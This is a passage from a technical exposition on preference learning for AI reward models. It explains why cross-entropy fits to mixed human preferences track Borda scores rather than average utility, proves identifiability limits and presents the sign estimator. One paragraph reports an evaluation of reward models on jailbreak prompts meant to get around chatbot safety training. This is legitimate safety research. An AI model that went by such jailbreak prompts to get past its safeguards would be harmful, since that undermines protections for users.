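Every majority favors the answer with the higher average utility, but the fit ranks B first because B beats C unanimously. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that such populations exist. Using only the direction of each majority, the idea behind the sign estimator, would rank all three answers correctly here.

Borda voting also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. In this example, if the 55 people who want A pretended to prefer C to B, B's Borda score would fall to 0.47 and A would come first.

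If choices are not noisy, a person's contribution to an answer's Borda score is the answer's percentile in her own ranking, no matter how much more she values it than the other answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues observe that this underweights extreme utilities. They think this is a mistake in the Pell Grant case, but warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

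In a simulation testing the theorem, each answer is a number a between 0 and 1. For answers below 0.8, everyone has utility a. For answers of 0.8 or more, half the people have utility 2a and the other half have utility 0. Average utility is therefore always a, and the best answer is 1. But its Borda score is only 0.55, the same as for the answer 0.45, because half the population ranks it at the bottom. The learned utilities closely followed the Borda score rather than average utility.

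Their experiment with real data mixes comparisons made under different instructions, rather than comparisons from people with different tastes. In Anthropic's HH data, annotators chose the more helpful answer in some comparisons and the less harmful answer in others. The researchers trained reward models on each part and on the two combined, then tested them on jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a chatbot's safety training. The model trained on helpfulness scored the unsafe response higher for 52.4% of the prompts, the harmlessness model for 3.7%, and the combined model for 25.1%. This shows that pooling two standards affects safety. It is weaker evidence about the Borda score, since the comparison doesn't include a model that averages the two utilities.

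### How the choice of pairs changes the ranking

Shirali and colleagues extend the theorem to data in which some answers appear more often than others. Each answer's Borda score is then its win rate against an alternative drawn from the data-collection distribution. They prove the same result for the reward implied by a policy trained with DPO.

Their earlier example, in which a change in sampling reversed the ranking, has two equally common types of people.

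| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility to type A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Utility to type B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

Answer 2 beats answer 1 in 50.2% of choices, but answer 1 beats answer 3 in 57.5% and answer 2 beats answer 3 in only 52.0%. The more often answer 3 appears in the data, the more this difference raises answer 1's fitted reward relative to answer 2's. If answers 1 and 2 have equal shares, the fit ranks answer 1 above answer 2 once answer 3's share passes 3.7%, which explains the reversal between 2% and 4%.

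The Borda scores are almost tied at those shares, so a real dataset could give either ranking by chance. But when all three answers are equally common, answer 1 leads by 1.7 percentage points. That gap is detectable in a large dataset, so more data would make the developer more confident in the wrong ranking.

The ranking also depends on how noisy people's choices are. With equal sampling, halving the choice sharpness κ from 1 to 0.5 puts answer 2 back in first place. The logistic function is nearly straight around zero, where σ(κt) is about 1/2 + κt/4. If everyone's choices are noisy enough, win rates therefore depend almost entirely on average utility differences, and the Borda ranking approaches the ranking by average utility. But each choice then carries less information, so learning the ranking takes more data.

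The earlier example of summary lengths works like the 70/30 example. A medium summary is worth 1 more than a short one to two of the three groups and 3 less to the third, and the numbers are the same when it is compared with a long one. Medium summaries narrowly win both comparisons, so the cross-entropy fit ranks them first, even though they have the lowest average utility.

This result is sensitive to small changes in the utilities. If the two utilities of 4 were 4.5, medium summaries would win only 49.7% of choices and come last in the Borda ranking too. The fit favors a compromise only when the compromise gets enough narrow wins to outweigh the votes of people who strongly dislike it.

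Shirali and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulation with 40 possible answers arranged in a circle. Three groups had their favorite answers 10 steps apart. The policy that maximized average utility favored the two outer groups' answers, while DPO favored the middle group's.

They also looked for the problem in surveys by the Pew Research Center. In one, 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, choosing from four options that ran from "very likely" (A) to "not at all likely" (D). The researchers divided respondents into Republicans (45%), Democrats (48%) and others (7%), and inferred each group's utilities from how often it chose each option. With equal sampling, the Borda score ranked C first, even though it was each group's second or third choice. The average utility ranked D first. Moving 20% of the sampling probability to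 different options was enough to change the Borda winner.

Changing the sampling could alter the Borda ranking for 306 (20%) of 1,519 questions from 19 Pew surveys, and the top option for 136. For half of the 306, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability was enough to change the ranking. But Shirali and colleagues add that the Borda and average rankings agreed for most questions, possibly because the groups often answered similarly.

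The survey results also depend on the strong assumption that all members of a political group have the same utilities and that their answers differ only through noise. If half of a group firmly prefers one option and half firmly prefers another, the method treats every member as undecided between them. The electric-car example therefore shows that the two rules can give different results on realistic response rates, but it is weak evidence about which option has the higher average utility among real people.

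Another of their experiments gives a rough idea of how often a real reward model makes mistakes. They took pairs of answers from the HH data and simulated three types of people, who preferred long, short and mid-length text respectively. A reward model based on Llama-3-8B, trained on anonymous choices, ranked 89.6% of test pairs in the same order as the average utility. A model trained only on choices that all three types agreed on reached 93.9%. So differences between the types seem to account for about four percentage points of the error, and the rest probably comes from limited data and imperfect training.

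### Linear utilities: a reweighted average

A linear reward model usually can't reproduce the Borda ranking exactly, because it can't give every answer its own score. Aouad and colleagues work out what it recovers instead, assuming feature differences x are normally distributed with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ.

The fitted vector θ̂ minimizes the cross-entropy loss, so the derivative of the loss at θ̂ is zero. This gives

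E[x σ(x·θ̂)] = E[x σ(x·θ)],

where the left side is an average over pairs and the right side is an average over pairs and people. If each answer had a feature of its own, this would be the equation from the Borda proof.

The next step is Stein's lemma, a form of integration by parts for normal distributions. For any smooth function g that doesn't grow too fast, it gives E[x g(x)] = Σ E[∇g(x)], where ∇g is the gradient of g. The gradient of σ(x·θ) is σ′(x·θ)θ, so applying the lemma to both sides gives

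Σ θ̂ E[σ′(x·θ̂)] = Σ E[σ′(x·θ)θ].

If the features vary in every direction, Σ is invertible and cancels. The remaining factor on the left, E[σ′(x·θ̂)], is a positive number, so it affects only the length of θ̂. Therefore

θ̂ ∝ E[w(θ)θ], where w(θ) = E_x[σ′(x·θ)].

The weight w(θ) is the variance of that person's yes-or-no choice, averaged over pairs, because σ′ = σ(1 − σ). The variance is 0.25 for a person who chooses at random and close to zero for one whose choices are almost certain. The cross-entropy fit therefore recovers the direction of a weighted mean of people's utility vectors, with less weight on people who have strong preferences.

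The table shows how this works for different strengths of preference, where strength is the standard deviation of a person's utility gap across pairs. A person's influence on the fit is their weight multiplied by their strength. In an unweighted average, their influence would be proportional to their strength.

| Strength of preference | Weight w | Pull on the fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.207 | 0.21 |
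| 2 | 0.151 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.075 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.039 | 0.39 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.40 |

A person whose preferences are ten times as strong as another's has less than twice the influence. With normally distributed x, a person's influence, w(θ)θ, approaches a limit of about 0.4 as her preferences get stronger. Aouad and colleagues claim that it tends to zero, so that the people who care most are ignored, but this appears to be a mistake. Their claim is true for a single fixed pair, where the choice eventually becomes certain. When x is normally distributed, however, even a person with very strong preferences is nearly indifferent on some pairs, and the proportion of such pairs shrinks only in inverse proportion to the strength of her preferences. The fit therefore caps her influence but does not remove it, as in the 70/30 example, where the minority's votes still count.

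This cap reduces the influence of attributes that people disagree about. Suppose everyone has a weight of 1 on the first attribute, while weights on the second are normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 3, so the mean utility vector is (1, 1). Let x have independent standard normal components.

Consider two people whose weights on the second attribute are 4 and −2. Both are 3 away from the mean of 1, so they balance each other in the unweighted average. But the first person has stronger preferences overall and gets a weight w of 0.089, compared with 0.141 for the second. The same happens for every such pair, so the weighted mean of the second attribute moves toward zero.

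Numerical integration gives a fit proportional to (1, 0.62), which is 13 degrees from the true direction. The fit misranks about 7% of all pairs in this population. For example, if one answer has one unit more of the second attribute than another and 0.8 units less of the first, it is better by 0.2 on average, but the fit ranks it lower because 0.62 − 0.8 is negative. With a standard deviation of 1 instead of 3, the fit would be proportional to (1, 0.86), so the error grows with the amount of disagreement.

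### When the bias vanishes

In this example, deviations from the mean are as likely in one direction as in the opposite one, so symmetric heterogeneity does not guarantee an unbiased cross-entropy fit. Aouad and colleagues prove this with a simpler population, in which half the people have θ = (2, −1) and half have θ = (0, 1). The mean is (1, 0), but the first half have stronger preferences and so get less weight. The fit is proportional to about (1, 0.23), again 13 degrees from the direction of the mean.

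Their Proposition 4 gives a sufficient condition for the fit to recover the right direction when x has independent standard normal components. Each person's deviation from the mean has a part parallel to θ̄ and a part perpendicular to it. The condition is that, among people with the same parallel part, each perpendicular part is as common as its opposite. Two people with the same parallel part and opposite perpendicular parts have utility vectors of the same length, so they get the same weight w and their perpendicular parts cancel.

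They comment that if θ is normally distributed, this condition essentially requires a diagonal covariance matrix, meaning that people's weights on different attributes are uncorrelated. The (1, 1) example shows that this isn't sufficient, since its covariance matrix is diagonal, with variances 0 and 9, but the fit is biased. In that example, a person who puts unusually high weight on the second attribute deviates from the mean both along the mean direction and perpendicular to it. These two deviations are perfectly correlated across people, so the perpendicular ones can't cancel.

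Whether the fit has the right direction depends on whether θ̄ is an eigenvector of the covariance matrix C, meaning that Cθ̄ is a multiple of θ̄. For a normal distribution, this is equivalent to the parallel and perpendicular parts being uncorrelated. In the example, Cθ̄ is (0, 9), which isn't a multiple of (1, 1). If both variances were 5 and the covariance were 4, Cθ̄ would be (9, 9), and the fit would have the right direction even though C isn't diagonal. The comment by Aouad and colleagues is correct if one of the coordinate axes points along θ̄.

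For normally distributed θ, the eigenvector condition is also necessary. The weight w(θ) is a mixture of functions of the form exp(−b‖θ‖²/2), with different positive values of b. Multiplying a normal density with mean m and variance c by one of these functions moves its mean to m/(1 + bc). Along the principal axes of C, each component of the mean therefore shrinks, and components with more variance shrink more. The direction stays the same only if all the nonzero components of θ̄ have equal variance, which makes θ̄ an eigenvector of C. Otherwise, the fit gives too little relative weight to whatever people disagree about most.

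The condition also depends on the choice of pairs. If x has covariance Σ, CΣθ̄ must be a multiple of θ̄. A developer can therefore create or remove bias by changing which features vary between the answers, even if nobody's preferences change.

The direction of the fit is also unbiased if people differ only in how strongly they care or how carefully they answer. These differences only rescale θ, so every person's θ is a positive multiple of the same vector, and any weighted average has the right direction.

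For an unrestricted reward function, Siththaranjan and colleagues give another sufficient condition. The fit ranks answers by average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent and identically distributed across answers, provided that small differences between deviations are possible. An answer with higher average utility then does better against every other answer, so it has a higher Borda score. The condition is reasonable for random errors but less plausible for lasting tastes, since a person who likes detail more than most people do will also like many detailed answers more than they do, and some answers are much more controversial than others.

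### When one reward function fits a mixed population

How well the model fits the data is a separate question from the bias. Pukdee and colleagues study this question for comparison data in general, whether or not people's utilities differ. They show that minimizing the cross-entropy loss is equivalent to minimizing the average KL divergence between the true and predicted win rates, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. The fit is therefore the Bradley-Terry model closest to the data under this weighted divergence.

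In the earlier example with two, one and zero units of detail, A beat B and B beat C in 74% of choices each, but A beat C in only 75%. If the data contains all three pairs equally often, the best fit puts the rewards of neighboring answers 0.74 apart. This predicts a win rate of 68% between neighbors, which is too low, and 81% for A against C, which is too high. If the developer never compares A with C, the best fit puts neighbors 1.05 apart and matches both remaining win rates. The ranking is correct either way, but the size of the reward gaps depends on which pairs the developer compares. Both fits underestimate the average utility gap between neighbors, which is 2.

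Pukdee and colleagues confirmed this behavior in a simulation. They altered a set of win rates so that no Bradley-Terry model could match them, without changing the closest such model. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned rewards were about as close to that model as in the unaltered case. But the predicted win rates were wrong by an average of 6.6 percentage points, compared with 2.8 in the unaltered case.

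They also describe a way of generating data that always produces Bradley-Terry win rates. For each prompt, it draws the preferred answer from one distribution and, independently, the rejected answer from another. The right score for an answer is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the first distribution to its probability under the second. An answer that makes up 20% of preferred answers and 10% of rejected ones gets a score of log 2, or 0.69. Conversely, any set of Bradley-Terry win rates could have come from a process like this, though the process might compare some pairs more or less often than the original data did.

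A developer can satisfy this independence condition by using separate generators for good and bad answers. Creating the preferred answer by editing the rejected one violates it, and the authors treat a strong violation as a warning that the Bradley-Terry model may not fit. Differences in taste can also break independence. If some people always choose long answers and others always choose short ones, a long winner makes a short loser more likely.

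But the fit can produce the wrong ranking even when a population's win rates follow the Bradley-Terry model. In the summary example, scores of 0.013 for medium and 0 for the other two reproduce all three win rates exactly. A developer who tested this reward model on new choices from the same population would find its predictions perfectly calibrated, even though it ranks the answer with the lowest average utility first.

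## Whether anonymous single choices can determine the average

The standard fit can rank answers wrongly even with unlimited data. For some populations no other method would do better, because the records don't contain enough information to recover the average. If each anonymous person makes one choice, unlimited data gives only the win rate for each pair of answers. Average utility is therefore not identifiable if two populations can have the same win rates but different rankings by average utility.

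### A population that looks indifferent

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, construct an extreme case. A small minority values one answer, a, at 1 and all the others at 0. The majority values a at 0 and each of the others at a small amount ε. Everyone follows the Bradley-Terry model with choice sharpness κ (β in the paper). If p is the minority's share, the win rate of a against any other answer is

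p σ(κ) + (1 − p) σ(−κε).

This equals one half when

p = (σ(κε) − ½) / (σ(κ) + σ(κε) − 1).

With κ = 5 and ε = 0.01, the minority's share is about 2.5%.

| | Minority (2.5%) | Majority (97.5%) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility of a | 1 | 0 | 0.0247 |
| Utility of each other answer | 0 | 0.01 | 0.0098 |
| Chance of picking a over another answer | 99.3% | 48.8% | 50.0% |

The average utility of a is 2.53 times that of any other answer. But in every comparison, whether or not it includes a, the two answers are equally likely to be chosen. The data would look the same if a different answer had been the minority's favorite.

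No method can therefore find the best answer except by luck. With m answers, any method picks at least one of them with probability 1/m or less, and that answer could be the minority's favorite. So with 10 answers, for every method there is a population in which the best answer's average utility is at least 2.2 times what the method achieves. With 100 answers, the ratio is at least 2.5.

The factor of 2.53 comes from the curve of the logistic function. Near zero, choice probability rises at a rate of κ/4, or 1.25 per unit of utility, and the majority's small preference has this full effect. The minority's utility gap of 1 raises the probability by only 0.493, from 50% to 99.3%, and 1.25/0.493 is 2.53. In general, the ratio approaches

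(κ/2) × (1 + e^(−κ)) / (1 − e^(−κ))

as ε shrinks. It is 1.08 for κ = 1 and 5.0 for κ = 10. Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a smaller worst-case ratio when there are many answers and each person makes one comparison.

They also point out that the problem would disappear if choice probabilities were linear in utility. Caragiannis and Procaccia studied such a model in 2011, in which each person votes for an answer with probability equal to their utility for it. The number of votes for an answer is then an unbiased estimate of its total utility.

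If each person makes several comparisons, a method could detect that a few people repeatedly choose *a*. In that case, the proof covers only methods that rarely pick an answer that loses to every other answer. Most standard voting rules have this property. Raising the majority's utility slightly makes *a* lose every comparison by a tiny margin, so these methods rarely pick it, even though it is the best answer.

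### Different averages behind the same win rate

Shirali and colleagues prove a related result (Proposition 5.1) that no algorithm can learn the ranking by average utility from anonymous choices if there are at least two answers and two types of people, and choice probabilities vary continuously with utility. They credit Siththaranjan and colleagues with an earlier version for noise-free choices, and Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang with extending it to the Bradley-Terry model.

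One of their three proofs starts from two equally common types who pick a certain answer over any other with probabilities ⅔ + τ and ⅔ − τ. The win rate is ⅔ for every τ, but the answer's average advantage is

½ log[(4/9 − τ²) / (1/9 − τ²)].

(The paper leaves out the factor of ½, which doesn't affect the argument.) The average advantage is 0.69 when τ = 0 and 1.41 when τ = 0.3, so it can double without any change in the data.

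Mixing such populations, with the answers relabelled, makes the ranking ambiguous as well. In a simple version with two answers, half the people come from the τ = 0.3 population and half from the τ = 0 population with the labels swapped.

| Share of people | Utility of answer 1 minus answer 2 | Chance of picking answer 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.37 | 96.7% |
| 25% | −0.55 | 36.7% |
| 50% | −0.69 | 33.3% |
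| Everyone | 0.36 | 50.0% |

Answer 1 is better on average. Swapping the labels makes answer 2 better on average but leaves the win rate at 50%.

The problem also arises without an exact tie. Suppose answer 1 wins 75% of choices. Everyone might have a utility gap of 1.1 in its favor, or 80% of people might have a gap of 2.7 in its favor and 20% a gap of 20 against it. In the second case, the average gap is −1.8, so answer 2 is better on average. With only two answers, any win rate strictly between 0 and 100% is compatible with either answer being better on average.

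*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves a similar limit for individual questions. Anonymous yes-or-no labels determine one number for each question, but unless the labels are unanimous, they leave two other measures of the disagreement undetermined. Asking each person the same question several times provides more information, but Aiyer and Shao show that for any fixed number of repeats, averaging people's separately fitted utilities can still give the wrong sign.

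Another proof by Shirali and colleagues multiplies everyone's utilities by γ, then adds enough indifferent people to reduce the original group's share to 1/γ. The average utilities stay the same, but as γ grows, the data looks more and more like coin tosses. An algorithm whose required sample size depended only on the average utilities would have to find the right ranking from coin tosses. It would also have to find the opposite ranking from the same coin tosses, because one could change a population with opposite preferences in the same way.

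This proof establishes less than the previous one, because a developer with enough data would eventually find the right answer in each population it considers. It shows only that no single sample size is enough for all of them. If everyone values answer 1 one unit more than answer 2, answer 1 wins 73% of choices. With γ = 100, 1% of people have a gap of 100 and the rest are indifferent, so answer 1 wins 50.5% of choices, and distinguishing that from a tie would take about 38,000 choices. With γ = 1,000, it would take about 3.8 million.

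The remaining proof combines dilution with Friedgut, Kalai and Naor's robust version of Arrow's theorem. Arrow's theorem says that if a voting rule for three or more options decides each pair using only the votes on that pair, always produces a consistent ranking and respects unanimity, it must copy a single voter. In the robust version, a neutral rule that decides pairs separately and is almost always consistent must almost always copy a single voter. A reliable algorithm for learning average utility could decide each pair separately and would almost always be consistent, even when dilution makes the votes nearly random. It would therefore have to almost always copy a single voter, which ranking by average utility doesn't do.

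### Why linear features change the result

In these constructions, each answer's utility is a separate number, so people's utilities for one pair of answers can be unrelated to their utilities for another. Linear utilities link the pairs, because a person's weights θ are the same for all of them. When the weights differ between people, economists call the logit model a random-coefficients or mixed logit. *The random coefficients logit model is identified* (Fox, Kim and colleagues, 2011) proves that choices determine the whole distribution of weights in the multinomial version of this model, where people choose among several options. The features need to vary only over a small range.

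To see how features help, suppose the three types in the last table have weights θ = 3.37, −0.55 and −0.69 on a single feature. The mean weight is 0.36. The reversed population has the same weights with opposite signs.

| Feature difference x | Win rate in the original population | Win rate in the reversed population |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50.9% | 49.1% |
| 0.5 | 52.6% | 47.4% |
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
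| 2 | 41.2% | 58.8% |

The populations look the same at x = 1 but differ at the other values. The answer with the higher average utility wins for small x but loses at x = 2, because by then people with strong preferences are already almost certain to choose it, while the others have become more likely to reject it.

A short calculation, separate from the proof by Fox and colleagues, shows why small differences reveal the mean. The win rate is P(x) = E[σ(x·θ)], and its gradient is

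∇P(x) = E[σ′(x·θ)θ].

Moving the derivative inside the average is valid if people's weights have a finite mean length, because σ′ is never larger than ¼. At x = 0, σ′ is exactly ¼ for everyone, so

∇P(0) = θ̄/4.

If the data includes pairs arbitrarily close to x = 0 in every direction, the win rates therefore determine the mean utility vector, including its length. The calculation doesn't require symmetric heterogeneity. The gradient at zero weights everyone equally because everyone is equally undecided between two nearly identical answers, whereas the cross-entropy fit does not weight everyone equally.

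Aouad and colleagues assume that x has a probability density that stays above some positive number when x is near zero. They call this the weakest known condition under which choices identify the mean, and credit it to Fox and colleagues.

Pairwise choices determine the mean of people's weights but not the whole distribution. If half the population has weights θ and half has −θ, every win rate is 50%, just as it would be if everyone were indifferent. Choices among three answers can distinguish these cases. Suppose half the people have a weight of 2 on detail and half have −2, and everyone chooses among two equally plain answers and one with one more unit of detail. People pick the detailed answer 42.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% if everyone were indifferent.

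### The price of using near-identical answers

Comparisons between near-identical answers carry little information. In the example with three types, the win rate at x = 0.1 is 0.9 percentage points above 50%, and detecting that difference takes about 12,500 choices. At x = 0.01, it takes about 1.2 million. Larger differences between answers give a stronger signal, but the win rate then no longer depends on the mean alone. At x = 0.5, estimating the mean weight from the slope from zero gives 0.21 instead of 0.36.

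Near-identical pairs are also rare when there are many features. If x is spread evenly over a 10-dimensional ball centered at zero, only one pair in 1,024 has an x within half the ball's radius of the center, and only one in ten billion has an x within a tenth. A developer could create more close pairs by editing answers slightly, but the signal would still be weak. Text can't vary continuously, so even a one-word edit changes the features by some minimum amount.

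A simple estimate of the gradient has to balance these problems. With n pairs and d features, about nhᵈ pairs have feature differences within a distance h of zero. Sampling noise in the gradient is then about 1/(h√(nhᵈ)), while the error from the nonlinearity of σ is about h². The best choice of h makes the two equal, which gives a total error proportional to n^(−2/(d+6)). Halving the error then takes 256 times as much data with 10 features, and about 9 × 10¹⁵ times as much with 100. A method that also fits the cubic terms in the win rate could use larger differences, but with 100 features it would have to fit 171,700 of these terms.

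Estimating the whole distribution of tastes is harder still. Gautier and Kitamura (2009), in *Nonparametric estimation in random coefficients binary choice models*, study a model in which a person with weights θ says yes to a choice described by x when x·θ is positive. One component of x is always 1, so its random weight includes the noise in the choice. Only the direction of θ affects choices, so they treat each person as a point on a sphere. The probability of a yes is then the share of people in the half of the sphere centered on the direction of x.

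Averaging over half a sphere gives a sharp cluster of people almost the same effect on choices as a more spread-out one, and recovering the detail magnifies sampling errors. The averaging also loses part of the distribution, since adding the same number of people at opposite points raises every half's count equally. To avoid this loss, Gautier and Kitamura assume that everyone is in the same half of the sphere, for example because nobody likes paying more. They also need the variable features to range over all possible values.

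Under further conditions on the data, the error of their estimator shrinks roughly as N^(−s/(2s+2d−1)), where N is the number of choices, d is the number of weights and s measures how smooth the distribution is. With s = 2, halving the error takes about 2,900 times as much data for 10 weights and 4 × 10³⁰ times as much for 100. Aouad and colleagues use 2,880 features in their experiments, which would make the factor 868 digits long. Their own method estimates only the direction of the mean and uses symmetry to avoid estimating the distribution. They note that Fox and colleagues don't provide a practical estimator, although one of the two identification arguments in Fox and colleagues' paper is constructive.

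People may also choose differently when two answers are almost the same. Someone who sees no difference might pick the first or the longer answer out of habit. Showing the answers in random order cancels a preference for the first position, but if people follow position in four out of five close choices, the gradient is only a fifth as large. A habit of picking longer answers is harder to correct, because the gradient would include the habit as if it were part of people's utilities. And if a person ignores every difference below some threshold, we can't learn her utilities from choices between answers that close.

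Dilution remains a problem with linear features. Suppose 1% of people have a weight of 100 on one feature and the rest have a weight of 0. The mean weight is 1, and the win rate's gradient at x = 0 is ¼, the same as if everyone had a weight of 1. But at x = 0.1, the win rate is 50.5% instead of 52.5%, and it stays close to the line with that gradient only when x is well below 0.01. Unlimited data would still reveal the mean, but any guarantee for a limited sample must also restrict the population, for example by limiting how strong people's preferences can be.

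### Which assumptions make the difference

Linearity helps but is not strictly necessary. Suppose a developer has a series of answers leading from answer 2 to answer 1 in ten steps, and each step changes every person's utility by a tenth of that person's utility gap between the two answers. With the same three types, the win rate at each step is 50.9%. Multiplying the excess over 50% by four gives an average utility gain of 0.035 per step, or 0.35 in total, close to the true 0.36. The construction by Gölz and colleagues has no such intermediate answers.

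The developer would still have to know which answers are close in utility. Anonymous choices can't show this, because strong preferences that cancel out also give a win rate near 50%. In a linear model, the developer can tell from the features, because a small enough x implies a small utility gap for anyone whose weights are not extreme.

Even pairs close to zero are not always necessary in principle. If the strength of people's preferences is bounded, the win rate is an analytic function of x, so its exact values in any small region determine its values everywhere, including near zero. But extrapolating to zero from distant pairs would greatly magnify any error in the measured win rates, so this has little practical use.

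Any smooth choice curve, logistic or not, gives a gradient proportional to θ̄ if its slope at zero is positive and the same for everyone. For the logistic curve this slope is ¼, which affects the estimated length of θ̄ but not its direction. If the slope differs between people, the gradient is instead proportional to E[κθ], the mean of θ measured in units of each person's own noise.

However, the choices can determine the average only if they are noisy. Suppose half the population has weights (1, 0), the other half has (0, 1), and everyone always picks the answer with the higher utility. Multiplying the first group's weights by ten would move the mean weight vector from 45 degrees to about 6 degrees from the first axis, but no one's choices would change, even between near-identical answers.

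## When the sign of the majority matches the sign of the mean

Comparisons between near-identical answers can identify the mean utility vector of almost any population, but only with an impractical amount of data. Learning requires less data if we assume that people's utilities are distributed symmetrically around the mean. The majority then prefers the answer with the higher average utility in every pair, even when the two answers are very different.

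On a single pair, the sign estimator and the standard cross-entropy fit both rank answer 1 above answer 2 if answer 1's win rate is above one half. They differ only when one reward function has to cover many pairs. The cross-entropy fit depends on the size of every win rate, and if one function can't match them all, the best fit may reverse some of the majorities. The sign estimator uses only the direction of each choice and selects the reward function that agrees with the most choices. It can therefore correct errors that come from combining pairs, but not those that arise because the majority on a pair prefers the answer with the lower mean utility.

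### The proof for one pair

Let m = ū(answer 1) − ū(answer 2) be the average advantage of answer 1, and let e be a person's deviation from it, so that the person's utility gap is m + e. Symmetric heterogeneity means that e and −e have the same distribution. Aouad and colleagues prove (Proposition 2) that under this condition the win rate P is above one half exactly when m is positive.

Since e and −e are equally likely, swapping them leaves the win rate unchanged, so P = E[σ(m + e)] = E[σ(m − e)]. The average of the two expressions is

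P = ½ E[σ(m + e) + σ(m − e)].

The logistic function satisfies σ(−t) = 1 − σ(t), so σ(m − e) = 1 − σ(e − m). Substituting this gives

P − ½ = ½ E[σ(e + m) − σ(e − m)].

Because σ is increasing, the difference in brackets has the same sign as m for every e, and is zero if m is zero. This completes the proof.

The argument matches each person with a mirror image on the other side of the average. If m = 1, someone with a gap of 4 has a mirror image with a gap of −2. The first picks answer 1 with probability 98.2% and the second with probability 11.9%, for an average of 55.1%. The average is above 50% because the second person is slightly less certain than the first. If nobody's choices were noisy, the pair would tie.

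Disagreement therefore shrinks the majority without reversing it. With an average advantage of 1, people choose answer 1 in 73.1% of comparisons if everyone agrees, 55.1% if the deviations from that average are ±3, and 50.005% if they are ±10.

The proof uses only two facts about σ, that it is increasing and that σ(t) + σ(−t) = 1, so it also works for other symmetric noise. People can also differ in choice sharpness κ, as long as mirror images have the same κ. If the person with a gap of 4 had κ = 0.1 and the person with a gap of −2 had κ = 1, answer 1 would win only 35.9% of choices.

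### From one pair to a whole reward function

Most pairs in a preference dataset appear once, with one label, so nobody can observe the majority on any of them. The sign estimator gets around this by pooling the labels. With y = 1 for a choice of answer 1 and y = 0 for answer 2, it looks for the reward function r that maximizes the average of

(2y − 1) × sign(r₁ − r₂).

This is the share of choices that r predicts correctly minus the share it gets wrong. A single label is a very noisy measurement of the majority preference, but its expected value, 2P − 1, has the same sign as that preference. With unlimited data, the estimator therefore maximizes the average over pairs of (2P − 1) × sign(r₁ − r₂). On each pair, r scores highest when it matches the majority. If the win rate is 60%, matching the majority predicts 60% of the choices correctly, while opposing it predicts 40%.

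Under symmetric heterogeneity, the population-average utility ū ranks every pair of answers as the majority does, so no reward function can predict more choices correctly. Any function that predicts equally many must rank the answers as ū does, except on pairs that have no chance of appearing in the data. This result, Theorem 1 of Aouad and colleagues, doesn't require linear utilities, but the reward model must be flexible enough to produce the same ranking as ū.

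A population of two equally common types always satisfies the condition, because the two types are mirror images of each other around the average. The three-answer example from Shirali and colleagues, where the standard fit's ranking depended on the sampling, has such a population. Answer 2 wins a majority against both of the others, and answer 1 beats answer 3. The sign estimator therefore ranks them 2, 1, 3 whatever the sampling, which matches the order of their average utilities. But it could need a great deal of data to find this ranking, because answer 2 wins only 50.2% of comparisons with answer 1.

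### The direction of the mean in a linear model

In a linear model, if the deviation vector θ − θ̄ has the same distribution across the population as its negative, then x·(θ − θ̄) is symmetric for every pair's feature difference x. In that case, by Corollary 1 of Aouad and colleagues, no direction predicts more choices than the mean utility direction, and no other direction predicts as many if the data covers a region around x = 0.

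The case of two features shows what the second condition is for. Each candidate direction divides the plane of possible x into two halves, one where it favors answer 1 and one where it favors answer 2. The dividing lines for two different directions both pass through the origin, and the directions favor different answers for pairs in the two opposite wedges between the lines. However narrow these wedges are, they reach the origin, so some pairs near x = 0 must fall inside them, and a wrong direction loses agreement on those pairs.

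The same condition appeared in the previous section, where near-identical answers revealed the mean through the slope of the win rate. The result here doesn't need near-identical answers. If every x had length 1 and every direction were equally common, each wedge would still contain some pairs and the result would still hold. The sign estimator can therefore learn from answers that differ a lot, which an estimate of the slope at zero can't do.

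The two-type population with half the people at θ = (2, −1) and half at (0, 1) shows the gain over the standard fit. The mean is (1, 0), and the cross-entropy direction is about 13 degrees away from it. For a pair with x = (x₁, x₂), the two types have utility gaps a = 2x₁ − x₂ and b = x₂. A majority chooses answer 1 if σ(a) + σ(b) > 1. Since 1 − σ(b) = σ(−b), this means σ(a) > σ(−b), or a + b > 0. Here a + b = 2x₁, so a majority chooses answer 1 exactly when x₁ is positive, which is also when answer 1 has the higher average utility.

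When x = (0.2, −1), the first type has a gap of 1.4 and picks answer 1 with probability 80.2%, while the second has a gap of −1 and picks it with probability 26.9%. Answer 1 wins 53.6% of choices and has an average advantage of 0.2. The cross-entropy direction, about (1, 0.23), gives answer 1 a score of 0.2 − 0.23 = −0.03 relative to answer 2, so the standard fit ranks this pair in the opposite order from both the majority and the average. This happens on about 7% of pairs if x has independent standard normal components.

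However, the misranked pairs are all fairly close contests. By numerical integration, the correct direction's predictive accuracy is only about 0.3 percentage points higher than the cross-entropy direction's. This difference would probably be undetectable on a small test set.

### Which deviations have to be symmetric

Even if people's deviations from the average utility are symmetric for each answer separately, the sign of the majority may not match the sign of the mean. Suppose two answers have the same average utility and there are three equally common types of people.

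| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation for answer 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Deviation for answer 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Difference | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Chance of picking answer 1 | 88.1% | 26.9% | 26.9% |

Each answer's deviations are 1, 0 and −1 in equal shares, which is symmetric, but the differences between the two answers are 2, −1 and −1, which is not. Answer 1 wins only 47.3% of choices although the average utilities are equal. If answer 1 were better on average by less than 0.16, answer 2 would still win most choices.

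The same numbers work in a linear model. If the three types deviate from the mean by (1, −1), (−1, 0) and (0, 1) on detail and warmth, each feature's weights are symmetric across people, but their joint distribution isn't. A researcher who estimated everyone's weights and plotted a separate histogram for each feature would miss the asymmetry. The condition has to hold for every combination of features that can separate two answers.

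Symmetry isn't necessary, though. If everyone's θ is a positive multiple of the same vector, people agree on every ranking, so the option the majority prefers also has the higher mean utility, however unevenly the strength of their preferences is distributed.

### The maximum score estimator

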